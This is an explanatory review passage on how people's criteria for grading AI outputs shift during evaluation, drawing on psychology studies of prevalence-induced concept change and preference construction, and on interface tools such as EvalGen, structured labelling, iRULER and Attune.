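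Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) asked 29 chemistry instructors (seven faculty members and 22 graduate students) to grade real exam answers. Eight revised their rubric or their idea of the expected answer when they came across a new idea in a student's answer. Several wanted to read some answers before writing a rubric.

Their reasons varied. One faculty member learned something from an answer that made a clever argument about chemical bonding they had never considered. Another said that if many students shared a misunderstanding, they would adjust the rubric because they accepted some of the blame as the teacher. This second reason is about fairness to students, and it has no obvious equivalent when the outputs come from a language model, since nobody is owed a more lenient criterion when a model keeps failing it.

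A third instructor gave one point out of six to a student who "clearly gets it", to be consistent with everyone else's grades. One of the EvalGen developers did much the same thing. This kind of consistency is easier to justify in an exam, because the students are competing under rules that should apply equally to all of them.

The study probably understates how much rubrics change, because each instructor saw only two answers to each question. It also shows how little experts may agree. Three of the 12 answers received 0% from one instructor and 100% from another. For an average answer, the researchers' statistical model predicted a score of 68% from first-year graduate students and 47% from more experienced instructors. Even a rubric that one expert has carefully revised may differ noticeably from the one another expert would want.

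Instructors sometimes need to reword a rubric even though their own standard hasn't changed. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), which reports a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, gives the example of a criterion requiring students to understand "substitutes in consumption". If a student wrote only that two goods were "substitutes", the AI often accepted the answer but instructors did not. The instructors had a stricter criterion in mind than the written one, and they could see the difference only once the AI applied the written version. The paper recommends using such disagreements to find imprecise criteria and adding examples to clarify them.

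### Who should write which criteria?

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow that uses each group where it seems strongest. Experts first write detailed criteria from the task alone, before any output can influence them. This follows a long-standing recommendation in education to write the rubric before reading students' work. If there is money for it, experts return later to review outputs and annotate errors and omissions. The researchers want this review to be slow because they think quick scoring makes people more likely to adjust their standards to match the outputs.

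Lay people join only after there are outputs to read. They comment on clarity, layout and tone, ideally during usability tests that the developers would run anyway, so collecting their criteria takes little extra work. The researchers worry less about outputs influencing lay people, whose role is to say how an answer works for them as users.

Language models contribute mainly at the start, before they have seen outputs. They check that the criteria cover everything in the prompt and help people turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can test. They can also apply the finished criteria to large numbers of outputs. But people sometimes leave a criterion vague on purpose so that evaluators will discuss difficult cases, and the researchers advise against forcing all such criteria into true-or-false statements.

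Asking experts for criteria before they see outputs is a sensible precaution even if those criteria later change, because the experts can compare their original list with the revised one and ask what prompted each difference. Making the second expert review optional is a weakness. A team that skipped it to save money would lose the criteria that experts wrote in response to errors, which are the hardest for anyone else to replace. Lay people could probably supply the missing criteria about clarity, but they are less likely to notice that advice to limit a nutrient lacks proper evidence.

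The advice to keep models away from outputs also needs updating. It made sense for models that copied whatever they read, but more recent methods use outputs to find faults that the first rubric missed. A team could have a model search for such faults and let experts decide which ones deserve a criterion, which might make the second review easy enough to keep. Szymanski and colleagues have not tried their workflow in practice, so its benefits and drawbacks are still guesswork.

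## Does a revised criterion reflect a better standard, the model's habits or inconsistency?

Suppose a doctor grades AI-written summaries of medical studies. In the morning she passes one that doesn't say how many patients took part. In the afternoon she sees the same summary again and fails it for leaving the number out. At least five explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the rubric.

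She may have needed the number all along and only realized it while grading, in which case the afternoon grade is the better guide to what she wants. Or she may have had no preference until one summary happened to give the number and she liked having it. In that case, other summaries might have led her to a different preference.

She may also have fitted her standard to what the model usually produces, which is called accommodation. If most of the summaries she read that day gave the number, one without it would stand out, and she may have raised her standard to match. People can also lower a standard this way, when a fault appears so often that they stop counting it.

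Her criteria may also have stayed the same. She may have become stricter about everything during the afternoon and blamed the missing number because it was easy to point to, which would be a leniency shift. Or the summary may be a borderline case that she passes on some readings and fails on others, which is inconsistency.

A revised criterion can have several of these causes at once. Anyone settling on a target function would want to keep a requirement that the doctor discovered, but would have less reason to keep one that came from a passing preference or from the habits of the model they hope to improve. Leniency and inconsistency call for adjusting or averaging the grades rather than rewriting the rubric.

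### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest test is a repeated control, an output that the person graded earlier and now grades again without warning. Even someone whose criteria never change will grade some repeated outputs differently, so a single changed grade is weak evidence that a criterion has changed. If a person makes a mistake with probability e each time they give a pass-or-fail grade, their two grades for the same output will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% therefore changes 18% of repeated grades, which is about the share of pages that the machine learning experts in Amershi's study labelled differently after four weeks.

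The direction of the changes is more informative, as it was with Amershi's experts, because slips should roughly cancel out. Suppose 18 of 100 repeated grades change. If nine go each way, slips are a good explanation. If 16 go from pass to fail and two go the other way, slips probably aren't the whole explanation, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 760 tries. The person may have become stricter or adopted a new criterion. Separate grades for each criterion help distinguish these, because growing strictness should lower grades on several criteria at once, while a new rule about patient numbers should affect only the summaries that omit them.

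Another test is to have people grade the same outputs in a new order. If tiredness makes the doctor strict, she will be strict with whatever she reads late in the day. If she compares each summary with the last few, her grades will depend on what came just before. But once she knows she needs the number of patients, the order should make little difference to how she applies that requirement.

Switching models can show whether a grader discovered a real requirement or just got used to one model's outputs. The doctor could grade summaries from model A, then from model B, then from A again. Suppose A usually gives the number of patients and B rarely does. She should keep failing summaries that lack the number, whichever model wrote them, if she discovered a real requirement, but relax with B and become strict again when A returns if she had just got used to A.

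A comparison group can reread the task without seeing any outputs, for as long as the others spend grading. If people in this group also think of the number of patients, they needed only more time, not the outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* had no such group.

| Explanation | Old outputs graded again | Same outputs in a new order | Outputs from a different model | Second look without outputs |
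|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered requirement | Grades change where the requirement applies, and stay changed | Little effect once the person knows the requirement | Requirement still applies | May produce the same requirement |
| Preference formed on the spot | The change may fade | Early outputs can alter the preference | May not carry over | Rarely produces the same preference |
| Accommodation | Grades follow the recent mix of outputs | Grades depend on what came just before | Standard moves again | No change |
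| Leniency shift | Most changes go the same way | Grades depend on the time in the session | Same shift for every model | No new criteria |
| Inconsistency | Changes go both ways | Changes go both ways | Changes are about as frequent | New criteria vary between attempts |

The explanations predict some of the same results, so a team would need more than one of these tests. For example, a grader may think of a discovered requirement only when an output breaks it, in which case the second look without outputs would miss it. The EvalGen study used none of these tests. Most of the evidence about why standards change comes from psychology experiments on simpler judgements.

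### When faults become rare

People can shift a standard simply because the mix of cases has changed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. In the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at half for the other. By the end, the students who saw few blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other group's judgements barely changed.

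The students widened a category as examples of it became rarer, which the researchers call prevalence-induced concept change. This happened when the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common (39 students), and when the drop was sudden (37 students). When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category (22 students).

In another version, with 91 students, the researchers asked some participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout. They also offered some of this group $10 for being among the five most consistent. Neither measure prevented the shift. The estimated effect was somewhat larger with the instruction alone than without it, and smaller when money was also offered. Asking graders to be consistent is unlikely to be enough to prevent drift.

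In the version most like grading AI outputs, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to tell people that a plant relieves itching when it causes it. The students had to read and make moral judgements, and they could take as long as they liked, whereas in the version with dots, each dot appeared for half a second.

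The experiments show that students' standards moved, but not that they got worse, because nobody can say whether a student's early or late answer about a bluish-purple dot was correct. Levari and colleagues point out that some standards ought to move. A shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run short, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Similarly, a person choosing the best of today's summaries can adjust their standard to what is available, but a person whose grades will measure progress over several months needs a steadier one.

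If graders judge faults in AI outputs the way the students judged blue dots, they will become stricter as a model improves. Borderline outputs that they used to pass will start to look bad, so they will underestimate how much the model has improved. With a poor model, they may become more tolerant instead. That would be consistent with the developers relaxing their rule about proper nouns, although the developers deliberately reworded a written criterion and the students had no written rule.

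One explanation for the effect is range–frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe in words. A simple version of the formula is:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here J is how bad an output seems, R is its position between the mildest and worst outputs in the batch, F is the share of outputs that are milder, and w is the weight people give to R. If an output's faults rate 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the batch is spread evenly over that scale, R and F are both 0.5, so J is 0.5. If the model then improves until 90% of outputs are milder than this one, though a few still rate 10, F rises to 0.9 while R stays at 0.5. With equal weights, J rises to (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.7, so the output seems worse even though it hasn't changed.

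In the formula, adding an output that rates 20 to the batch lowers R to 0.25 and brings J back down to about 0.58. Albrecht and Spektor report a similar result from Levari in 2022, in which widening the range of the rarer category reduced or removed the effect. Keeping a few very bad outputs in every batch might therefore help graders hold their standard, though this is an extrapolation from much simpler stimuli.

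### How robust is the effect?

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online with 51 people, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened the category, as before. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they narrowed the category. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes. The results were similar, except that people who had just done the version with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

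The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to searching for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

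Someone grading outputs against their own criteria gets no feedback on whether their grades are correct, because their own opinion is the only answer key. They are more likely to widen the category of bad outputs as faults become rare. A grader who trains on answers marked by someone else may do the opposite and overlook rare faults. A small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained leaned towards the more common category, possibly because its labels worked like feedback.

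Attempts to repeat the original findings have had mixed results. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found the colour shift again in two experiments. The mix of dots also affected how similar colours seemed when people were not sorting them into categories, which suggests that more than the choice of cut-off changes. However, a March 2026 comment on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a FORRT page seeking new replications, mentions a student's failed online replication of the first dot study. The commenter had reproduced the original result from the original data.

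In 2024, Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications project reran a related study of 419 young women, which had found that they judged more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The rerun, with 201 women, found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the original finding because both studies rarely showed the in-between bodies on which judgements were most likely to shift, and the smaller sample was less likely to detect a change.

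People also seem to differ in how much they shift. In Ammalainen and Eppinger's study of 81 people, *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, those who were more confident in their judgements before a category became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. Working out clear criteria at the start might make graders more confident, but the study measured confidence and didn't try to raise it.

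Together, the experiments suggest that accommodation is a serious possibility whenever the quality of the outputs changes. But they can't show how large the effect is for someone who reads long outputs with a written rubric available.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Grading can reveal a standard only if the grader already has one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often construct preferences while answering a question about them. His evidence is that people can give systematically different answers to two versions of a question that should get the same answer.

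The classic demonstration is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which reports three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later priced each one separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. An invented example is a 90% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $18. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, so the size of the prize influences prices more than choices.

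Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same preference reversals outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, whether or not the bets favoured them.

A reversal like this could easily happen with AI outputs. The doctor might prefer the shorter of two summaries when she sees them side by side, but score the longer one higher when she grades each separately, because its extra detail is easier to give credit for. If so, neither method directly measures her real standard, and more grading by one method will not remove the disagreement. A team can check for this by collecting both scores and side-by-side choices on some of the same outputs. If they disagree, the team would have to decide which method is closer to how people will use the summaries.

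Preferences that people form while deciding may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that the changes in preference caused by making a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. If grading works the same way, a criterion that seems important to a grader might not matter to them a few hours later.

Such a criterion can stay in a rubric long after the person has stopped caring about it. Suppose the doctor writes "must give the number of patients" after reading one summary she liked, and an LLM judge then applies it to thousands of outputs. The judge will keep applying it even if her preference fades. An easy check would be to ask her a week later to write her criteria again without looking at the old list. She may leave out a sound criterion because she forgot it, but she should have to justify any omitted criterion before it goes into a target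 function.

Five of the nine developers in the EvalGen study graded with a questioning tone, saying things like "I guess". They may have been forming their preferences as they went, or they may have known what they wanted but been unsure how to apply it to an awkward case.

A preference that began during grading can still be a good one. People often learn what they like by trying things, and a doctor may have excellent reasons for wanting summaries to include the number of patients, even if she first thought of it while grading. The test is whether she still wants it later, when she sees different summaries and has to give her reasons.

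### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues do not think the developers in their study would have settled on fixed criteria if given an hour or two, because the developers had adapted their criteria to the model's outputs. If that is right, any change to the outputs could lead to further changes in the criteria, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that people may then need to grade again or rethink what they want.

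Some apparent changes in criteria may change only the number or wording used to apply a stable requirement. One developer, P3, wanted to look at a histogram of word counts for a batch of outputs and see whether the unusually long or short ones had other faults, such as rambling. A word limit chosen this way depends on the batch, so a wordier model might lead to a different limit even if P3's objection to rambling stayed the same.

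Shankar and colleagues compare evaluation with the courts, where new cases keep arriving and standards are never fully settled. One of their participants said that people know a bad output when they see it, echoing a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity in a 1964 case. The researchers cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defends this kind of judgement. He argues that a subjective decision isn't necessarily irrational, and that judges should admit when a ruling is only the best they can do for now and keep thinking about the problem.

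The comparison with courts is a better argument for continually discovering new criteria than for continually adjusting them to the model's habits. Courts revise their standards because cases raise questions that nobody had considered. A judge would be wrong to become more lenient about fraud because it was common that year. Courts also give written reasons, so later judges can see whether a new ruling extends an old principle or abandons it. A grader who only clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down leaves no such record.

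Whether criteria settle therefore depends on why they are changing. If people revise their criteria because they discover new faults, the revisions should slow down as they grade more outputs from the same model, because the common faults turn up early. If people are getting used to a model's habits, the revisions should start again with each new model. If people form preferences on the spot and never write down their reasons, their criteria could keep changing even with one model.

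New models complicate this because they also bring new faults, so discovery can restart too. The kind of change is a better clue than the number of changes. If the doctor discovers a requirement while reading model B's summaries, she should still want it when she goes back to model A's, even if A always met it. If she has accommodated to B, she will have moved the threshold on a criterion she already had, and may move it back when she returns to A's summaries. Shankar and colleagues couldn't separate these cases because their developers graded outputs from only one model.

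### Is complete advance specification impossible?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria drift makes it impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. The word "completely" makes this easier to accept, because a list is incomplete if it lacks even one criterion the person would want, and nobody can foresee every way an output might go wrong in an open-ended task.

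But the study itself found only that five of nine developers started with lists that were incomplete or badly worded. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all developers who do this would run from 21% to 86%.

The developers also had little time to learn the task. Someone who has spent a year reading an earlier model's summaries knows far more about likely faults and could probably anticipate more of a new model's mistakes. In one sense, they would be specifying criteria in advance, because they would write them before seeing the new outputs, but they would be relying on experience gained from reading old ones.

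An incomplete list can also contain criteria that never change. A company may have a legal duty to keep patients' names out of its summaries, and a website may have room for only 100 words. Reading a hundred outputs wouldn't give anyone a reason to revise either rule. Shankar and colleagues provide evidence that some criteria depend on the outputs, but they don't count the criteria that people left alone, so their study can't show what share of a typical rubric is unstable.

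At least when quality is a matter of judgement, people should not expect a list of criteria to be complete if they wrote it without reading any outputs. That means a first draft isn't final, but they can still settle some criteria on the first day and keep the others open until they have tested them by grading.

### When to stop looking for new criteria

Qualitative researchers face a similar problem. Someone who interviews nurses about stress can't interview every nurse or know in advance what the nurses will mention. Many researchers continue until several interviews in a row add no new theme, a point they call saturation. Graders could use the same rule and stop when several outputs in a row haven't led them to add or change a criterion.

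The length of that run matters because a short one can miss uncommon faults. One of the EvalGen developers thought that everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. If each output independently has a probability p of containing a fault, the chance that the fault doesn't appear in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. A sample of 20 therefore has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects one output in 20, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects one in 100.

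If a grader changes no criteria while grading 20 randomly chosen outputs, up to 14% of all outputs could still prompt a change, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 such outputs, the limit falls to about 3%. These figures are slightly too low for someone who keeps grading until they get a run with no changes, because they will sometimes stop after a run that had none by chance.

Kinds of fault that have appeared in only one output suggest that there are others the grader hasn't seen yet. A grader can roughly estimate how many new kinds to expect in the next output by dividing the number of kinds seen in exactly one output by the number of outputs read, a method based on work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a grader has read 50 outputs and five kinds of fault have each appeared in just one of them, the estimate is 5 ÷ 50, or one new kind for every ten further outputs, so it would be too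 early to stop reading.

Saturation is a reasonable rule for deciding when further grading is no longer worth the time, but it offers little protection against rare, serious faults. If one summary in 1,000 reveals a patient's name, a sample of 100 summaries has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Teams need to anticipate these faults or search for them deliberately, because ordinary grading will probably miss them.

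A run of outputs that prompts no new criteria can also mean that the grader has stopped noticing problems. A grader who is tired or has become used to a model's vague conclusions will not add a criterion against vagueness. Repeating control outputs from the start of the session can reveal this, if the grader now passes vague outputs that they failed earlier. Several graders can reach saturation together and miss the same problems, much as the people in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* converged on features of the outputs they had all read.

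Finally, saturation applies only to the kind of outputs that people sampled. A grader who has finished with one model's summaries could read a batch from a second model before fixing the criteria. If the second batch adds no new criteria either, the grader has more reason to think that the criteria concern summaries in general and not one model's habits. In a self-improvement run the outputs are supposed to change, so people would have to sample again from later versions of the system to check whether their criteria still cover what matters.

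## How can an interface help people work out their criteria?

An ordinary grading screen has one button for "good" and one for "bad". Graders who change their minds about a criterion have to remember which earlier outputs it affects, find them and grade them again. In EvalGen, developers also had to leave the grading screen to add a criterion. Designers have tried several ways to make this easier, such as letting people group doubtful items or having a language model draft the criteria.

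### Structured labelling

Suppose someone is labelling pictures to train a cat detector and comes to a picture of a cat poster. A traditional labelling tool makes them choose "cat" or "not cat" straight away and doesn't record that they hesitated. If another cat poster appears an hour later, they may choose the other label.

Kulesza and colleagues designed structured labelling so that people could postpone such decisions and remember how they had made them. The labeller sorts items under "yes", "no" and "could be", and can create named groups within each category. In Amershi's example, the groups include "cat poster" and "lions". A labeller who eventually decides that posters count as cats can relabel them all by moving the group to "yes". Labellers can also merge two groups, or split one that turns out to contain two kinds of item.

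According to the University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5*, a second version of the tool adds a summary of each group's contents and a yellow star that marks a recommended group for the next item. It also shows thumbnails of similar items to help the labeller decide whether to create a new group.

Kulesza and colleagues studied concept evolution and these designs in five experiments, including the relabelling test with nine machine learning experts and a controlled lab study of the interfaces. With structured labelling, people revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than with the traditional method. They also preferred structured labelling. The differences in revisions, consistency and number of groups were statistically significant.

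Consistency alone is weak evidence, because someone who never reconsiders a bad first rule can still apply it consistently. These labellers changed their minds more and were still more consistent, which suggests that the groups helped them apply each change to all similar items. Some of the extra revisions may have happened only because groups are easy to move. The results don't show whether people ended up with better categories.

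The same design could work for AI outputs. A doctor who is unsure about several summaries of medical studies could put them under "could be" and name the group "number of patients missing". Once the group has five or six summaries, she can review them together and decide whether a summary must state the number of patients.

Grouping probably takes extra time, judging by related tools. In a small test of *VisJSClassificator* (2019), a graph-based tool for labelling pictures, one participant took 64 minutes to label 475 pictures, compared with 49 minutes using a standard tool. *FARPLS* (2024) describes a system for people who compare pairs of robot movements and choose the one they prefer. It shows extra information about each movement and monitors the labeller's attention. Its users were more consistent than a baseline group, but the reported test statistics imply that they took about nine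 minutes longer than the baseline average of 22.5 minutes.

### Criteria first or grades first?

Writing criteria first lets people record what they want before any output can influence them, while grading first gives them real faults to write about. Two of EvalGen's users came to favour grading first.

Those are only two opinions, and none of the user studies randomly assigned people to one order or the other. In the closest comparison, five language models wrote criteria with and without sample outputs, and neither condition was clearly better.

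*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a list of criteria written in advance will need changing. In the study, 12 people who had used LLM evaluators at work tried to improve a model's scores. Each spent 25 minutes on one task, such as prioritising patients, scoring essays or screening CVs, and asked for changes through a chat assistant. Nine of the 12 had trouble understanding the full range of the data, and participants discovered criteria gradually as they read the model's scores. One wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

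The two orders are easy to combine. A grader can spend ten minutes writing a first list of criteria, save a copy, and then start grading, expecting to change the list. Comparing the final list with the saved copy later shows which criteria came from reading outputs.

### One grade, several grades or a comparison?

Giving the whole output a single grade is quick, but a bad grade shows little about what went wrong. If an output has to meet four criteria, a fail could mean any of 15 combinations of unmet criteria (2⁴ − 1). Several of EvalGen's users wanted to grade each criterion separately.

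Grading each criterion separately takes longer. With 20 outputs and four criteria, a person has to give 80 grades instead of 20. They could save time by giving every output an overall grade and grading individual criteria only on the bad ones. If eight of the 20 outputs are bad, this takes 52 grades: 20 overall and 32 for individual criteria.

The overall grade is worth keeping even when people also grade each criterion. If an output meets every criterion but seems bad, a criterion may be missing. If an output breaks a criterion but seems good, that criterion may be too strict. The time-saving method would miss the second case unless a program checked the criteria on the good outputs.

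Separate grades also raise the question of how to combine them. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, use a weighted sum in their tool for writing rubrics and revising text:

Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) ÷ L

Here s is a text's level on each criterion, from 1 to L, and w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 100. In their example, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text's levels are 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so its score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) ÷ 5 = 56. If the writer thinks the text deserves about 80, then either the weights are wrong or the rubric leaves something out.

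A weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults. With the same weights, a text that reaches the top level on three criteria and the bottom level on the one weighted 20 would score 84. That may be fine if the weak point is creativity, but it would be a bad result if the weak point were keeping patients' names private. People therefore need to be able to make some criteria compulsory.

Another option is to show people two outputs and ask which is better. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared this with judging outputs one at a time. In the tool, built at IBM, the user writes a criterion and can record the result they expect for each output. An LLM judge then applies the criterion and explains its decisions, and the user can revise the criterion and run the judge again.

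The 15 participants all worked at IBM and had experience evaluating models. Each did three tasks with both methods, for a total of six sessions. The tasks were to judge summaries of a news article, answers to a question about company policy, and emails about an office Christmas party. Participants stopped when they were satisfied with their criterion.

Participants ran the judge 131 times in total, with 0.72 more runs per session when they judged outputs one at a time than when they compared them. That works out at about 1.8 runs per session with single outputs and 1.1 with comparisons, so people who compared outputs nearly always stopped after the first run. Either judging outputs one at a time encouraged people to refine their criteria, or it made it harder to get results from the judge that satisfied them. Participants also found the judge's explanations more helpful with single outputs,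 by 0.73 points on a five-point scale. They liked judging single outputs when they wanted clarity and control, and preferred comparisons for subtle or subjective qualities.

### Asking what was wrong

A written reason is often more useful than another grade. Unlike a thumbs-down, a reason such as "The summary doesn't give the number of patients" can become a criterion with little rewording. A reason also helps show whether a grader has changed a criterion or become more or less lenient.

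*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) tested how well a language model could turn reviewers' comments on particular passages into a rubric. The model drafts a rubric from the comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about a passage. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the reviewer's comment, at the same level of detail.

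The model then revises the rubric to correct its mistakes. It can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, or merge two that overlap. Each criterion must include examples and state when it applies, what the concern is, and how it differs from similar criteria. The researchers set aside a fifth of the documents for the final test.

Averaged over nine tasks, the prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the full method. Most of the improvement came from having a rubric, and revising it added much less.

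The average also overstates how effective the method was on real feedback. Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviews.

| Task | No rubric | Similar past comments | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real comments) | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.42 |
| Essays (real comments) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.71 |
| Average of the seven other tasks | 2.16 | 3.48 | 4.60 |

For the other seven tasks, a language model wrote the documents and the researchers created comments from existing rubrics. The method therefore had a rubric to recover, but real reviewers may not have one behind their comments. On the real comments, a revised rubric did only slightly better than showing the model a few similar past comments. The rubric still has the advantage that a person can read it and object to it.

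### Which outputs should people see?

Graders can spot differences more easily when they have something to compare an output with. The labellers in *VisJSClassificator* were less consistent when they couldn't see other pictures with the same label. An interface could show a few graded examples beside each new output. Using the same examples throughout would be safer than using the most recent outputs, because people can shift their standards to fit what they have just seen.

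The Cambridge lecture describes neurologists who had to rate short videos of patients with multiple sclerosis, sometimes for a whole working day or two. When a new interface let them sort several videos at once instead of rating each alone, the accuracy of the resulting algorithm improved by 10%. The researchers also tried choosing the videos that would give the algorithm the most information. This worked badly because those videos tended to be similar, and people found them tiring to tell apart.

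An interface for grading AI outputs would face the same problem if it showed only borderline cases. EvalGen alternates between outputs that seem good and outputs that seem bad, which is easier on the grader. But it ranks outputs using the checks it already has, so it can rank an output with a new kind of fault as good. Some randomly chosen outputs are therefore worth including too.

The faults people notice also depend on which models produced the outputs they read. Suppose a fault appears in 20% of model A's outputs and never in model B's. Someone who reads 24 outputs from B won't see it. If they read eight outputs each from A, B and a third model, they have an 83% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.8⁸), even if the third model never makes the mistake. They would be almost certain to see it in 24 outputs from A, so spreading the sample can also make a fault easier to miss.

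Twenty-four outputs are enough for a first session when the outputs are short, though a sample this small will usually not include rare faults. People grading long research reports may get through only a few in a sitting, so they will need several sessions or several graders.

### Editing criteria and regrading old outputs

Graders who add a criterion have to check earlier outputs against it, so they avoid making changes. Labellers using *VisJSClassificator* were reluctant to create a label because they would have to go back over pictures they had already labelled. If only one or two pictures needed the new label, they preferred to file them under "other".

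That may be harmless with pictures, but rare faults in AI outputs can be the most serious. Only two summaries out of several hundred might leak a patient's name. An interface can make a new criterion easier to apply to old outputs by listing the ones it might affect. Reasons and group names help, since a search for "patients" would find every summary the doctor had commented on for that reason. A language model could look for affected summaries she hadn't commented on, but the doctor should still give the new grades herself.

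Changing the wording of a criterion can also affect an LLM judge in unexpected ways. One of the 12 people in the study by Chopra and colleagues wanted a change to affect only a few items, but the model rescored everything. Another ran the same prompt twice and got a different spread of scores. This makes it hard to tell whether an edit worked. A simple precaution is to run the judge twice with the old wording to see how many grades change by chance.

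Chopra and colleagues built Attune to give people more control. An LLM compares items in pairs, and Attune turns the comparisons into scores, then works out criteria and scoring rules that describe those scores. The user can edit a criterion or rule, drag an item to a different score, or ask for changes in a chat. Attune turns each change into a fixed constraint on the next round of scoring. One of the 12 people had wanted a rule like this to stop any essay under 5,000 characters from scoring more than 5.

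Users can also score some items themselves and see how closely Attune's scores match. In the researchers' example, GPT-4.1 rated two simulated emergency patients 4 out of 4 for severity. A clinician agreed about the first but rated the second 2. For these two patients, the model's accuracy is 50% and its mean absolute error is (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

Accuracy figures based on a user's earlier scores can mislead if the user's criteria have changed since. A correct edit to a criterion could then lower the measured accuracy, because the system would apply the new criterion while the scores reflected the old one. The interface should mark those scores as out of date until the user has checked them.

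An interface should also ask people about contradictory grades before treating them as mistakes. *FARPLS* prompts people who label inconsistently to take a break, which is sensible if they are tired, but if they have changed their minds, it would be more useful to show them both items and ask which grade they now stand by.

### Letting a model suggest criteria

Suggested criteria save people from having to write their own from scratch, and most EvalGen users liked them. But accepting a reasonable criterion is much easier than noticing that a better one is missing.

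iRULER gives people feedback on criteria they are writing. It scores a draft rubric against a rubric for rubrics, which the researchers compiled from educational literature, and suggests improvements. Once the rubric is ready, a writer can use it to assess a text. Clicking on a level brings up an explanation of why the text did or didn't reach it, and the writer can ask for edits that would raise the score.

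Bai and colleagues tested iRULER's two parts separately, with 36 people creating rubrics and 48 revising a piece of writing. They compared iRULER with a read-only rubric and with ordinary written feedback from an LLM. iRULER led to the largest improvements in both rubrics and writing, and its users found it more helpful and easier to control. Six more people used the whole system on kinds of writing they chose.

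An LLM judge scored the results, and the researchers found that its scores agreed well with an existing set of expert grades and with two human experts. However, iRULER teaches people what a good rubric looks like, so its users had an advantage if the judge applied a similar standard. A general standard can show that a criterion is clear and has sensible levels, but not that it describes what the person who wrote it wants.

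Suggestions can come from other people too. Park (2024) tested DynamicLabels, which shows machine learning practitioners the labels that crowdworkers made for the same data. In a study with 16 practitioners, the crowd's labels helped them find edge cases and conflicts they might have missed. Chang and colleagues had earlier used disagreements between crowdworkers to find ambiguous parts of a category without writing guidelines first. Showing the person in charge such a disagreement leaves the decision to them, whereas showing them a finished criterion encourages them to agree with it.

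### Did the criteria get better?

A tool can make people more satisfied with their criteria without making the criteria any better. The main studies measured quite different things.

| Study | Participants or data | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | People labelling items in a lab | Traditional labelling | Consistency, revisions, preference |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Single outputs against comparisons | Number of runs, agreement with the judge, opinions |
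| Bai and colleagues | 36 rubric creators, 48 writers | Read-only rubric, written feedback | Quality of rubrics and writing, opinions |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Comments for nine tasks | No rubric, similar past comments | Prediction of unseen comments, match with reference rubrics |
| Chopra and colleagues | Three datasets, 8 experts | Prompt-based scoring | Accuracy on the datasets, experts' trust and confidence |

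iRULER and Feedback-to-Rubrics come closest to measuring better criteria. Bai and colleagues scored the rubrics themselves, though by a general standard. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether rubrics predicted comments on documents that had played no part in writing them, and also compared some with reference rubrics. This rules out a rubric that fits only the examples it came from. But predicting a reviewer's comments well could also mean reproducing the reviewer's bad habits.

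Attune scored items more accurately than ordinary prompting on three datasets. In the user study, eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation quickly came to trust its criteria. Their trust isn't evidence that the criteria were good, and trusting a model's proposed criteria so quickly could even be a reason for concern.

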